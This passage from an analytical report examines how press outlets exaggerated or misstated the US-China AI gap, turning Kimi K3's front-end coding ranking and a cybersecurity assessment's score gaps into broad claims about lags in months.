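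Within a day, press coverage turned Kimi K3's good result on one kind of task into a broader claim about the US lead over China. Arena voters had ranked the model first for front-end coding, the work of building web pages, and Sacks described that ranking correctly. On the same day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", based mainly on Arena's coding and text rankings. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, published by the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, Chow (2026) then wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. On the broad scales, Kimi K3 was between five weeks and five months behind, so "weeks" fits only the scale most favourable to the model.

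The September news agency report carried by ABC News cited Kimi K3's drop in the Intelligence Index as a sign that "China's AI lead is fluid", although the model had never led that ranking.

People summarising an assessment can also turn a gap in scores into a lag in time. The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI describes Kimi K3 as "significantly below" the best American models in cybersecurity, and its text, last updated in August, gives no lag in months. In late July, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations summarised the assessment as concluding that the model was likely "closer to six months behind". A reader could estimate such a figure from the assessment's chart of American and Chinese scores over time, but Kimi K3's position on that chart comes from a single benchmark. McGuire did keep the restriction to cybersecurity, which is the detail that summaries most often omit.

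One report also changed Hassabis' statement from an estimate of the current lag into a forecast. He had said that China was perhaps months behind, but TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that China would close the gap in a matter of months.

Huang had earlier used the "nanoseconds" phrase about chipmaking as well as AI, according to PC Gamer, which conflicts with his later view that America is generations ahead in chips. After the November interview, HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Warns U.S. Is ‘Nanoseconds Away’ From Losing The AI Race* presented the small gap he had described between two countries as an imminent U.S. defeat.

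Press accounts also disagree about the size of the initial American lead. Chow puts it at three years or more in late 2022, in line with some experts' estimates at the time, while DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) puts China "up to five years" behind before the gap narrowed to a few months. The evidence from that period points to a shorter lag. Chinese developers took between 17 and 27 months to match GPT-3, depending on whether Yuan 1.0 or GLM-130B counts as the first model to do so. Measuring from a five-year lag makes China's progress since then look more than twice as large as it was.
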